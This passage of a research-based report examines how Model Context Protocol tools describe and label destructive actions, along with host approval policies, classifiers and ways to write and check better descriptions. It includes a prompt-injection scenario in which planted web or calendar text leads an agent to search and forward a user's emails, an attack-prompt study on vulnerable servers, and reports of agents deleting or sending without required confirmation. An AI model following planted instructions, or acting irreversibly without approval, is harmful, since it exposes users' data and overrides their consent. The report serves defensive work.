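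The 40 fully listed repositories contained 1,519 tools, of which 319 were destructive. The program extracted 188 of the destructive tools and flagged 54 of those 188 (29%). It missed the other 131, often because the code registered them through wrappers or generated them from tables. A host receives the definitions from the running server, so it would not have missed those tools for that reason. But a host that relied on this rule would still have failed to flag 134 of the 188.

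A flag from this rule is informative. Of the 366 flagged tools that the models read, 269 (73%, before weighting) were destructive. The absence of a flag tells a host very little. Even if the program flagged no harmless tools in the 40 repositories, the share of destructive tools among the rest would be:

265 / (1,519 − 54) ≈ 18%

If it flagged any harmless tools, this share would be higher. The share among all 1,519 tools was 21%, so passing the test barely changes the odds.

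A language model would probably do better than a list of words. It might infer that a tool called `set_config` replaces the old settings. Yao and colleagues did not test this, because their models were given the code. A surveyor could repeat the classification with only the tool definitions and count how many of the destructive tools the models still identify.

### The chance that a silent tool is destructive

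We can use the figures from the 40 repositories and the 70% estimate to roughly calculate the risk from a tool with no warning. This calculation is illustrative because one of its inputs is an assumption.

Suppose 21% of tools are destructive, as in the 40 repositories. Of these, 70% have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step. Suppose also that 97% of harmless tools have neither. The 97% is assumed. It seems reasonable because a harmless tool gives its author little to warn about, but Yao and colleagues did not estimate it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a tool without a warning is destructive is:

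(0.21 × 0.70) / (0.21 × 0.70 + 0.79 × 0.97) ≈ 0.16

In a group of 1,000 tools, 147 destructive and 766 harmless ones would have no warning, so about 16% of the tools without a warning would be destructive. A missing warning lowers the estimated chance that a tool is destructive only from 21% to 16%, because most destructive tools have no warning either.

The table shows how the result changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

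| Changed input | Chance that a tool without a warning is destructive |
|---|---:|
| None | 16% |
| 80% of harmless tools have no warning | 19% |
| No harmless tool has a warning | 16% |
| 43% of destructive tools have no warning | 11% |
| 88% of destructive tools have no warning | 19% |
| 18.5% of tools are destructive | 14% |
| 10% of tools are destructive | 7% |

The result is most sensitive to the share of all tools that are destructive, and that share is uncertain. The 21% used here is an unweighted figure from 40 repositories, ten of which came from the 200 most popular. The row with 18.5% lowers the share by removing the 12% of destructive tools that the human check suggests were reversible or harmless. The 70% estimate matters less, though its interval still puts the result anywhere from 11% to 19%. The assumed 97% has little effect.

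The 16% is an average for tools about which the host has no other information. In this calculation, "no warning" means only that a tool has no label or confirmation step. The coding guide gives `delete_file` as an example of a tool with neither, and a host should treat that tool as riskier than `get_weather`. A harmless-looking description should lower the estimate, but not to zero, since Shi and colleagues found that about 2.5% of tools had an undeclared side effect as their main problem.

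### Safe labels, warnings and missing labels

The group without a warning also includes tools with a safe label, which marks a tool as read-only or non-destructive. Separating these from tools with no relevant label requires two more assumptions. Suppose 50% of harmless tools and 10% of destructive tools have a safe label, with that 10% being part of the 70% of destructive tools that have no warning. The 50% is a guess, and the 10% is close to a lower bound that follows from the policy comparison by Yao and colleagues described below.

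| Evidence in the definition or code | Destructive tools | Harmless tools | Chance that the tool is destructive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A warning or confirmation step | 63 | 24 | 72% |
| A safe label | 21 | 395 | 5% |
| Neither | 126 | 371 | 25% |
| All tools | 210 | 790 | 21% |

On these numbers, a host that relies on "safe" labels should treat an unlabeled tool as slightly riskier than average. A host that ignores those labels has to combine the second and third rows, which brings the figure back to 16%.

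A missing label also becomes stronger evidence of risk as more harmless tools are labelled safe. If a quarter of the harmless tools had a safe label, 18% of the unlabelled tools would be destructive. If three-quarters had one, the share would be 42%, because fewer harmless tools would remain unlabelled.

This reasoning works only if authors decide separately for each tool whether to add a label, but each server in Afsar's random sample had labels on either all of its tools or none. When a server has no labels, a missing label is not evidence about any particular tool, so the host can judge risk only from the 21% base rate and the tool's name and description.

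### Warnings that hosts and models ignore

A warning protects the user only if the host or the model acts on it. Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 agent-building kits). In 39 of them, a destructive label changed nothing. Some of these hosts asked the user with or without the label, and the others ran the tool without asking.

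The model may never see the label either. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office and an online shop in which every tool has a declared effect. They count an action as destructive if nobody can undo it, so sending an email is destructive. Before any training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation in one set of tests, although its instructions required it to confirm irreversible actions.

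Training greatly reduced such mistakes on familiar tools, but the models had learned to link confirmation to particular tool names and sought it much less often when the tools were new. Adding the effect labels to the text the model reads improved confirmation on new tools only a little. These were small models, with at most about four billion parameters, so larger ones may use labels better. The results still suggest that a host should not leave the decision to the model just because the definition contains a warning.

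### Asking the user unless a tool is labelled safe

Yao and colleagues also worked out the effect of changing host or server defaults. They paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and checked whether a person would have to approve the call. The results here cover the 25 applications, which include coding assistants, chat programs and workflow platforms.

| Policy | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless flagged tools for which the user is asked |
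|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions to the user | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool has a safe label | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person approves | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

All the percentages are shares of tool-application pairs. Each pair counts equally, however often people use the application, so the percentages do not measure how often users encounter each outcome.

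The 60.7% depends almost entirely on which applications are counted. Sixteen of the 25, or 64%, have no approval step by default, and servers' own questions and refusals reduce that by only 3.3 points. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the 60.7% to 47.5%.

Relaying servers' questions to users would help little because so few servers ask any. Some server developers assume the host will ask for confirmation. According to its instructions, a server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Making every destructive tool refuse to run without the user's approval would close the gap completely, but it would also break most of these tools because most applications cannot relay the request to the user. A server would refuse even if the user had already given approval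 through the host, because the server cannot see that approval.

Of the policies that leave the tools usable, asking for confirmation unless a tool is labeled safe reduces unapproved calls by far the most. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that are labeled safe, so the host doesn't ask, and the server doesn't require a person to confirm either. The true figure is probably higher, because it covers only tools the program flagged. When the researchers added the tools it had missed, the figure for all 41 hosts rose to at least 10.6%.

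Some of these labels may be accurate, since the protocol's narrower meaning of "destructive" does not cover sending an email. When a tool can make changes but is labelled non-destructive, Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the question only if the tool is also labelled closed-world, meaning that it doesn't deal with anything outside its own system. An accurately labelled email tool would not be closed-world, so Codex CLI would still ask. A stricter host could skip the question only for read-only tools. This would catch every tool wrongly labelled non-destructive, but users would see more prompts.

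### The case for treating silence as danger

The main argument for asking the user before running a tool whose description doesn't indicate whether it is destructive is that an unnecessary question takes a few seconds, while an unwanted deletion or payment may be permanent. If 16% or more of these tools are destructive, a host that assumes they are safe will often be wrong. By default, the protocol also treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive.

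ChatGPT treats any tool without a read-only label as one that makes changes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, and by default asks the user to confirm calls to such tools. The user can tell it to remember an approval for the rest of a conversation.

This policy also gives authors a reason to add labels, since a properly labelled search tool will run without interruptions. But falsely labelling a tool as safe brings the same benefit. If most hosts adopted the policy, authors annoyed by the prompts could avoid them by marking everything read-only, and the 5.4% would grow. The comparison by Yao and colleagues assumes that authors would keep their current labels.

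### The case against needless prompts

The increase from 32.5% to 82.6% is the policy's drawback. Both figures cover only tools that the program had flagged and the models then classified as harmless. They exclude harmless tools with ordinary names, such as an unlabelled `get_weather`, although a host would prompt the user about those too. They also count each tool once, whereas an agent might call a search tool dozens of times in an hour.

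The 32.5% is also an average of two very different groups. Seven of the applications, including Gemini CLI and the code editor Zed, prompt before ordinary MCP calls. Most of the others never prompt. Under the policy, Gemini CLI would prompt its users less often, because it would stop prompting for tools labeled safe. Users of Cline, a coding assistant with no approval step, would go from no prompts to a prompt for most of their tools.

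People who see many prompts tend to approve them without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. The company therefore tested 1,053 paid testers by including one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in each session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

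The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the experiment to support a change to its own product. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

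Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action ran under automatic approval. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the script could contain anything. A prompt for a tool with a vague description, such as `create_invoice`, also doesn't show the user what the action will do.

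A simple formula brings these considerations together. Asking is worthwhile if:

p × m × r × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the tool is destructive, *m* the chance that a destructive call is unwanted, *r* the chance that the user notices and rejects such a call, *L* the loss from the mistake, and *c* the burden of a prompt.

Suppose a silent tool has a 16% chance of being destructive, one destructive call in 100 is a mistake, and a prompt takes the user five seconds. If the user always noticed the mistake, asking would be worthwhile whenever a mistaken call would lose the user more than about 52 minutes of work. If the user noticed 13.6% of mistakes, as in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold would be about 6.4 hours, and at the 5% rate seen late in long sessions, more than 17 hours.

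Every case easily meets the threshold for a destroyed database, but not the one for a lost draft. The formula also leaves out how one prompt affects the next. Each needless question takes five seconds and may also lower *r* for the rest of the session.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a separate model that examines each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but that result may not carry over to MCP tools. A classifier can read a shell command and work out what it does, but for a tool on a remote server it has only the definition and the arguments. If the description doesn't mention that the tool deletes data, the classifier may miss the deletion for the same reason a user would.

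### What complete labels would still leave out

Even if every tool had four accurate annotations, a host would lack much of what it needs to judge a call. In their census paper, Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways a task can go wrong even though each tool works as designed. For each, they identify what a tool's interface would have to provide to prevent the failure and check whether the annotations can express that.

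| What goes wrong | Example | What the interface would have to offer | In the annotations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | An agent pays an invoice twice | A way to recognise a repeated request | Partly, through the idempotent label |
| Missing effect | An order goes ahead although the payment failed | A reliable record of whether a call took effect, and a way to complete several actions together | No |
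| Unneeded reversal | An agent refunds a payment that never happened | A way to check the outcome before undoing it | No |
| Leftover effect | A trip is off, but the flight is non-refundable | A way to prevent or undo the effect | No |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before the manager approves it | A preview, or a way to hold the action | No |
| Dependence on a cancelled step | Invitations name a room that the agent later gives up | A record of which actions depend on others | No |
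| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of a document | Coordination over shared resources | No; the open-world label shows only that the tool reaches outside |
| Outside reaction | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who sees an effect, and when | No |

The invoice example shows why even the partial answer in the first row is not enough. An agent calls a payment tool and the payment goes through, but the confirmation is lost, so the agent cannot determine whether the payment succeeded. If it calls the tool again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never took place.

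An accurate label would mark this tool as unsafe to repeat, as a warning against automatic retries. But the host still couldn't tell whether the first payment went through. A better tool would accept an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent sends with the request. If a second request arrived with the same key, the server would not pay again. The annotations have no field for such a key. An author can add it as a parameter and explain it in the description, but each agent then has to learn how that particular tool uses it.

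Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which frontier agents mistakenly repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the system had delivered the request twice.

The destructive label doesn't help with the non-refundable flight either, because booking a seat only adds a reservation. Trofimov and Novikov give an example in which an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed and neither tool does anything unexpected, but the bookings together exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel but not the flight.

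Risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The Model Context Protocol blog post on annotations points out that `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. It becomes dangerous if the agent can also read text from strangers and send data out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker could then plant instructions in a web page or calendar event that lead the agent to search the user's emails and forward them to the attacker. Even if every tool's description is accurate, a host has to look at the whole set of tools to see this risk.

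### Text from an unknown author

The arguments for and against asking about silent tools both rely partly on what tool authors write. A third position is that text from an unknown author, however reassuring, should not determine whether a tool runs without approval, because someone who wanted to steal data would label the tool read-only. Yao and colleagues assume that servers are honest, so their 5.4% covers mistakes and differences in definition rather than deliberate mislabeling.

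The blog post supports this position by contrasting a display title, which does little damage if false, with a read-only label, which is useful only if the host can trust it. It also distinguishes hints from contracts. A host can use a hint to inform a decision, but if safety depends on the statement being true, something other than the tool author's word has to enforce it.

A host can still usually act on a warning without knowing who wrote it, because an attacker gains nothing by warning that a harmless tool is destructive, apart from annoying the user. The host can let text from strangers raise its estimate of the risk but never lower it. In the illustrative example, such a host would estimate the risk at 16% for tools with a safe label and for tools with no label, and would ask about both.

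If asking the user is the host's only protection, this would lead to even more prompts than the policy with 82.6%, and users would pay even less attention to them. But a company that runs its own servers can check the labels against the code and then rely on them. For a stranger's server, the host can limit what the tool can reach and ask only about actions outside those limits. If a note-taking tool has access only to a backed-up copy of the user's notes and no connection to the internet, the host can let it run without asking, even if the description is one vague line.

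## Writing and enforcing better descriptions

Restricting what a tool can reach limits the damage from a poor description, but it doesn't help an agent choose the right tool or tell the user what a call will do. Only the tool's author can supply that information. Most gaps in descriptions probably come from how authors build servers, not from intent to mislead.

### Why authors write thin descriptions

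Many tools pass requests to a web interface that a company had already built for human programmers. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 official servers from a July 2025 catalogue and traced the tools of 114 from their code to the service they contact. On 87 servers, every tool used the company's REST API, a common kind of web interface for software, and on another 14, some tools did. These 101 servers make up 88.6% of those traced, but the share is probably lower among servers in general, because the study included only companies with a public REST API.

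Of the 87 servers, 80 did little more than fill in an API request, send it and return the response. Such tools use the API's terms. For example, GitHub's tool for searching repositories keeps the API's sorting options word for word, including `help-wanted-issues`. The API's manual may explain such options, or whether a request emails a customer, but the agent doesn't see the manual.

Authors don't turn every API operation into a tool, though. For 42 servers, the researchers could compare the tools with a machine-readable specification of the API. The median server offered 19% of the API's operations. Tools covered about 7% of the 867 delete operations in the sample, compared with 19% of the 3,418 operations that only read data. These figures are approximate because a language model matched most of the tools to operations. They still suggest that most authors already go through the API and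 decide what to offer, which would be a good time to write descriptions for agents.

Li observed that schema generators can't supply explanations the developer never wrote. Generating a whole server from an API specification can produce too much text. Mastouri and colleagues cite complaints that descriptions generated with FastMCP, a popular toolkit, overflowed the model's context.

Their own generator, AutoMCP, produced working tools in 76% of sampled cases, and in 94.2% after it repaired the specifications. But the repairs concerned logins, server addresses and required headers. The testers also named the tool to call in every prompt, so a tool could pass even if its description wouldn't help an agent find it.

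Authors may also hear few complaints about their descriptions. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) sorted 407 bug reports from Python servers into five categories. Documentation ranked fourth, with 29 of 419 labels (6.9%). But in the paper's survey of practitioners, which had 41 responses, 64.5% of those who answered the relevant question had encountered documentation faults, the second-highest share of any fault type.

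Documentation here means README files, tutorials and sample configurations, so neither figure measures faults in tool descriptions. The taxonomy has no category for those faults, possibly because people report a server that crashes but blame the model when it picks the wrong tool. It attributes 17 faults to the language model, including malformed calls, and poor descriptions could have caused some of these.

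### A procedure for authors

An author should work from the code, because an old description may already be wrong. These steps cover what an agent needs:

1. **Purpose.** State in one sentence what the tool does and to what. Shree, in *Why Most MCP Tools Fail Silently And How to Measure It*, a conference talk, recommends also using this sentence to distinguish the tool from similar ones on the same server.
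2. **When to use it and when not.** Name the alternative. The description in Glama's *delimit_tdqs_lint*, a tool that checks other descriptions, tells agents to use it before publishing a server, lists cases where they should not, and names the tools to use instead.
3. **Parameters.** Give the format, the unit and an example for each, and say where the agent can get the value. These notes belong in the input schema.
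4. **Return value.** Say what comes back and what an empty result means.
5. **Side effects.** List what the call changes, whom it notifies and what it costs. Say whether anyone can undo it, and with which tool.
6. **Repeated calls.** Say whether a second identical call does nothing, makes a duplicate or fails.
7. **Limits.** Include size limits, required permissions and what happens if the tool fails partway.
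8. **Annotations.** Set all four explicitly and check that they agree with the text.

The finished text doesn't have to follow this order. If a call does permanent damage, the first sentence should say so.

### A worked rewrite

This example is invented. A photo service offers a tool called `remove_album`, with one parameter, `album_id`, and no annotations. Its whole description is "Removes an album." After checking the code, the author replaces it with:

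> Permanently deletes one photo album and every photo in it. Links shared to them stop working immediately. Use only when the user asks to delete the photos too. To remove an album but keep its photos, use ungroup_album. Returns the number of photos deleted. Repeating the call returns "not found" and deletes nothing more. Fails without deleting anything if the album has more than 5,000 photos.

The author also adds a note to the parameter: "ID from list_albums, such as alb_2041; not the album's title."

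| Addition | Why the agent needs it |
|---|---|
| "every photo in it" | "Removes an album" could mean that the photos stay in the library |
| `ungroup_album` | An agent that is only tidying up now has a harmless alternative |
| The note on `album_id` | Two albums can have the same title, so a guess could delete the wrong one |
| The number of photos | The agent can tell the user exactly how much it deleted |
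| No restoration, broken links | The user can weigh the loss before approving, including the effect on other people |
| The result of a repeated call | If the connection breaks, the agent can safely call again |
| The 5,000-photo limit | After this error, the agent knows that the album is still complete |

The annotations mark the tool as destructive, idempotent, closed-world and not read-only. The idempotent label is correct only if the service never gives an old ID to a new album, which the author has to check. The tool is closed-world because it works only within the photo service.

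The author could also rename the tool `delete_album_and_photos`, which would help in hosts that show the model only names at first, but this would break any permission rules users had written for the old name.

### Length, context cost and host limits

The new description is about 430 characters long, up from 17, and adds roughly 100 tokens. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's Codex CLI, estimates that a tool definition typically takes 200 to 400 tokens, so 40 to 60 tools use 8,000 to 24,000 tokens before the user's first request. Lengthening the descriptions of 50 tools by 100 tokens each would add 5,000.

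This overhead is smaller in hosts that load definitions only when the model needs them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code by default loads only the tools' names at the start of a session, and the model searches for the rest of their definitions. The documentation advises authors to write server-wide instructions that explain which tasks the tools handle and when to search for them.

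Claude Code also cuts off tool descriptions and server instructions at 2 KB each, and the documentation recommends putting critical details near the start. *Claude CodeのMCPツール説明文に2,048字上限、実際のサーバーで測ってみた* (AI実用ラボ, 2026) quotes a changelog entry from 22 September 2026 that gives the limit as 2,048 characters and adds a setting to change it, though tool authors can't count on users to do so.

The rewritten album description uses about a fifth of this limit. But if a 3,000-character description explained every option and ended with "This also deletes the original files," Claude Code would cut the warning, and the author might never find out. Other hosts may also truncate descriptions. Cursor does, according to a reply in the forum thread *Notion MCP Tools Descriptions Incomplete/Truncated in Cursor, Causing Function Malfunctions*.

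The limit appears to exclude the input schema. The longest of six descriptions that AI実用ラボ measured had 685 characters, but that tool's full definition had 2,665. Moving parameter details into schema notes therefore leaves more room in the description to explain side effects, although the notes still take up context.

codescout, a server for working with code, sets a stricter limit. An automated test fails if any description exceeds 300 characters, and the agent can request a longer guide when it needs one. This suits advice on using a tool well, but a warning about permanent damage should stay in the short text, because an agent that sees no danger may not ask for the guide.

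According to MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, Claude has enforced a 64-character limit on tool names since late July 2026. A single longer name makes Claude reject the server and breaks the whole session. Servers that generate names from an API are most at risk. ToolUniverse's *MCP Tool Name Shortening* describes an automatic fix for that library's scientific tools.

In tests by Hasan and colleagues, shorter rewrites sometimes did as well as full ones, so cutting text need not hurt an agent's performance. An author who has to cut something should cut general advice before descriptions of side effects.

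### Adding security guidance

Some descriptions also tell the model which requests to refuse. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* tests whether this protects servers with taint-style vulnerabilities, which are code flaws that let untrusted text reach a sensitive operation such as a system command or a database query. The researchers used 53 known vulnerabilities to write 792 attack prompts for 130 tools on 45 servers, then gave the prompts to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

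The program SpellSmith estimates a tool's risks from its definition without reading the code. It then adds guidance to the description, listing the sensitive operation, the parameters that may carry untrusted text, the likely kinds of vulnerability, and the requests to refuse or check. The researchers compared this guidance with the original description, a general warning and a warning about the wrong vulnerability. They also tested each version with a reflection step, in which the model reconsiders a call before making it.

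| Guidance in the description | Successful attack attempts | With reflection |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Tool-specific guidance | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Without reflection, at least one attempt succeeded for 506 of the 792 prompts when the description had no guidance, and for 72 when it had tool-specific guidance.

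The correct guidance lowered the success rate by 49.9 points, only slightly more than the wrong warning, which lowered it by 46.7. Most of the benefit may come from any specific-sounding caution, accurate or not, which could make the model more reluctant to use the tool at all. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how often the guidance would block legitimate work. It also tested only one model, and newer ones may respond differently.

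Reflection alone worked better than any change to the description, but the host has to add it. The paper presents guidance as an alternative that takes less work than repairing code, since the repairs it examined changed an average of 204 lines and left the flaw exploitable in 4 of 41 cases. A warning is useful while the tool's author prepares a repair, but the server will still carry out a harmful call if the model makes it.

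### Linters and model-graded scores

Authors can check descriptions automatically before publishing them. The simplest checkers are linters, which apply fixed rules. One validator listed on Glama examines names, descriptions, parameter notes, annotations and output schemas, and returns a grade from A to F. Like Li's parameter check, such a program takes little compute and gives the same result each time. It would flag the missing parameter note and annotations on `remove_album`, but would probably accept "The album ID" as a note.

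A language model can judge whether a description is useful. *Tool Definition Quality Score (TDQS)* (punkpeye, 2026) introduced a score in April that Glama now applies to the servers in its directory. A program first extracts basic facts, such as how many parameters have descriptions, and rejects tools that have no description. A model then rates the remaining tools from 1 to 5 on six dimensions and explains each rating in two or three sentences. Shree gives the results for about 362,000 tools, although another slide in the same talk gives the total as 228,000.

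| Dimension | Weight | Average score | Tools below 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Purpose | 25% | 4.47 | 4.0% |
| Usage guidelines | 20% | 3.03 | 44.5% |
| Behaviour, including side effects | 20% | 2.90 | 46.1% |
| Parameters | 15% | 3.19 | 14.0% |
| Conciseness and structure | 10% | 4.47 | 3.8% |
| Completeness in context | 10% | 3.23 | 32.8% |

Glama's score covers side effects, which the rubric of Hasan and colleagues does not. Under that rubric, 56% of tools score below 3 for purpose, compared with 4% under Glama's. The samples, judges and instructions all differ, so a score from one system is a poor guide to the score the other would give.

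A tool passes with a weighted average of at least 3, and 73.5% do. The average can hide a serious gap. A deletion tool with the lowest score for behaviour and full marks for everything else would get:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2

That is well above the 3.5 needed for an A. A host using the score to judge risk would have to check the behaviour rating separately.

Glama's *Server Quality Checklist* also explains how the ratings combine into a score for a whole server:

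0.7 × (0.6 × average tool score + 0.4 × lowest tool score) + 0.3 × coherence

Coherence covers how well the tools fit together, including whether an agent can tell them apart. The formula penalises a server for even one badly described tool, but it penalises large catalogues less. The checklist's example is a research server with 187 tools, which Glama considers far too many and rates 1 out of 5 for tool count. But the tools average 4.2, the lowest scores 3, and coherence averages 2.75. The server's score is therefore about 3.4, and it passes.

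Other catalogues score quality on different criteria. In Arcade's *How ToolBench scores MCP servers*, tool definitions make up 50% of the score for a local server and 30% for a hosted one, which also undergoes live security checks. Chi's *How the Archestra MCP server quality score works* calls its score "a filter for triage, not a safety stamp" and describes how 40 of the 100 points go to protocol features and 20 to documentation.

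### Checks on behaviour and registry rules

None of these scores establishes that a description is true. Glama's documentation lists accurate disclosure of side effects among its criteria, but according to Shree's slides, the score covers the "tool definition - not behavior". A model that sees only the definition can detect a contradiction between the description and the annotations, but it can't detect that both are wrong.

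Glama runs separate checks on behaviour. It builds each open-source server in an isolated virtual machine and watches for suspicious activity, such as reading login keys or contacting an address that the code doesn't mention. For hosted servers, it compares each new set of definitions with the last and looks for instructions aimed at manipulating the model. These checks could expose a server that steals data at startup, but they are less likely to reveal what a tool does when an agent calls it, because the process Glama describes mainly involves listing tools.

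| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linter | Missing notes and annotations | Uninformative or false text |
| Model-graded score | Vague wording, missing guidance, contradictions within the definition | False text that sounds complete |
| Comparison with code, as in DCIChecker | False claims and undeclared side effects | Private code, outside services and local settings |
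| Watching a server run | Unexpected file access or network traffic | Effects of calls that nobody tried |

The official registry's entries contain no tool definitions, so the registry can't reject a server for a vague or false tool description by checking its entry alone. To catch such descriptions, it would have to start the server or read its code.

Glama requires anyone who submits an open-source server to prove that they control its repository, and it keeps the server out of search results until a build succeeds. Glama shows the description scores on the server's public page, where users can take them into account.

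### How false text can earn a high score

Suppose the photo service's author leaves the code as it is, so the tool still deletes photos permanently, but changes the description to this: "Moves one album and its photos to the bin, where the user can restore them for 30 days." The author adjusts the rest of the guidance to match and labels the tool non-destructive. The text is specific and complete, so a linter would pass it, and a model-graded score would probably be as high as for the true version. A host that relies on the label might run the tool without asking the user.

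A maintainer could make a description false without intending to deceive anyone. Glama shows maintainers where a description falls short and sometimes suggests text to add. If Glama points out that a description doesn't explain whether users can undo a deletion, a busy maintainer might ask a language model to fill the gap. A model without access to the code could reasonably write that deleted items go to a bin, since many services have one. If this service doesn't, the description would score higher than before despite now being false.

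Authors can guard against this by testing each important statement. For `remove_album`, a test could create a disposable album, delete it, try to restore the photos, and then repeat the call. Running the test with every release would also catch later code changes that make the description false. Directories could do the same for the riskiest tools. Glama already asks the maintainers of hosted servers for test accounts, so it could call those tools without touching anyone's real data.
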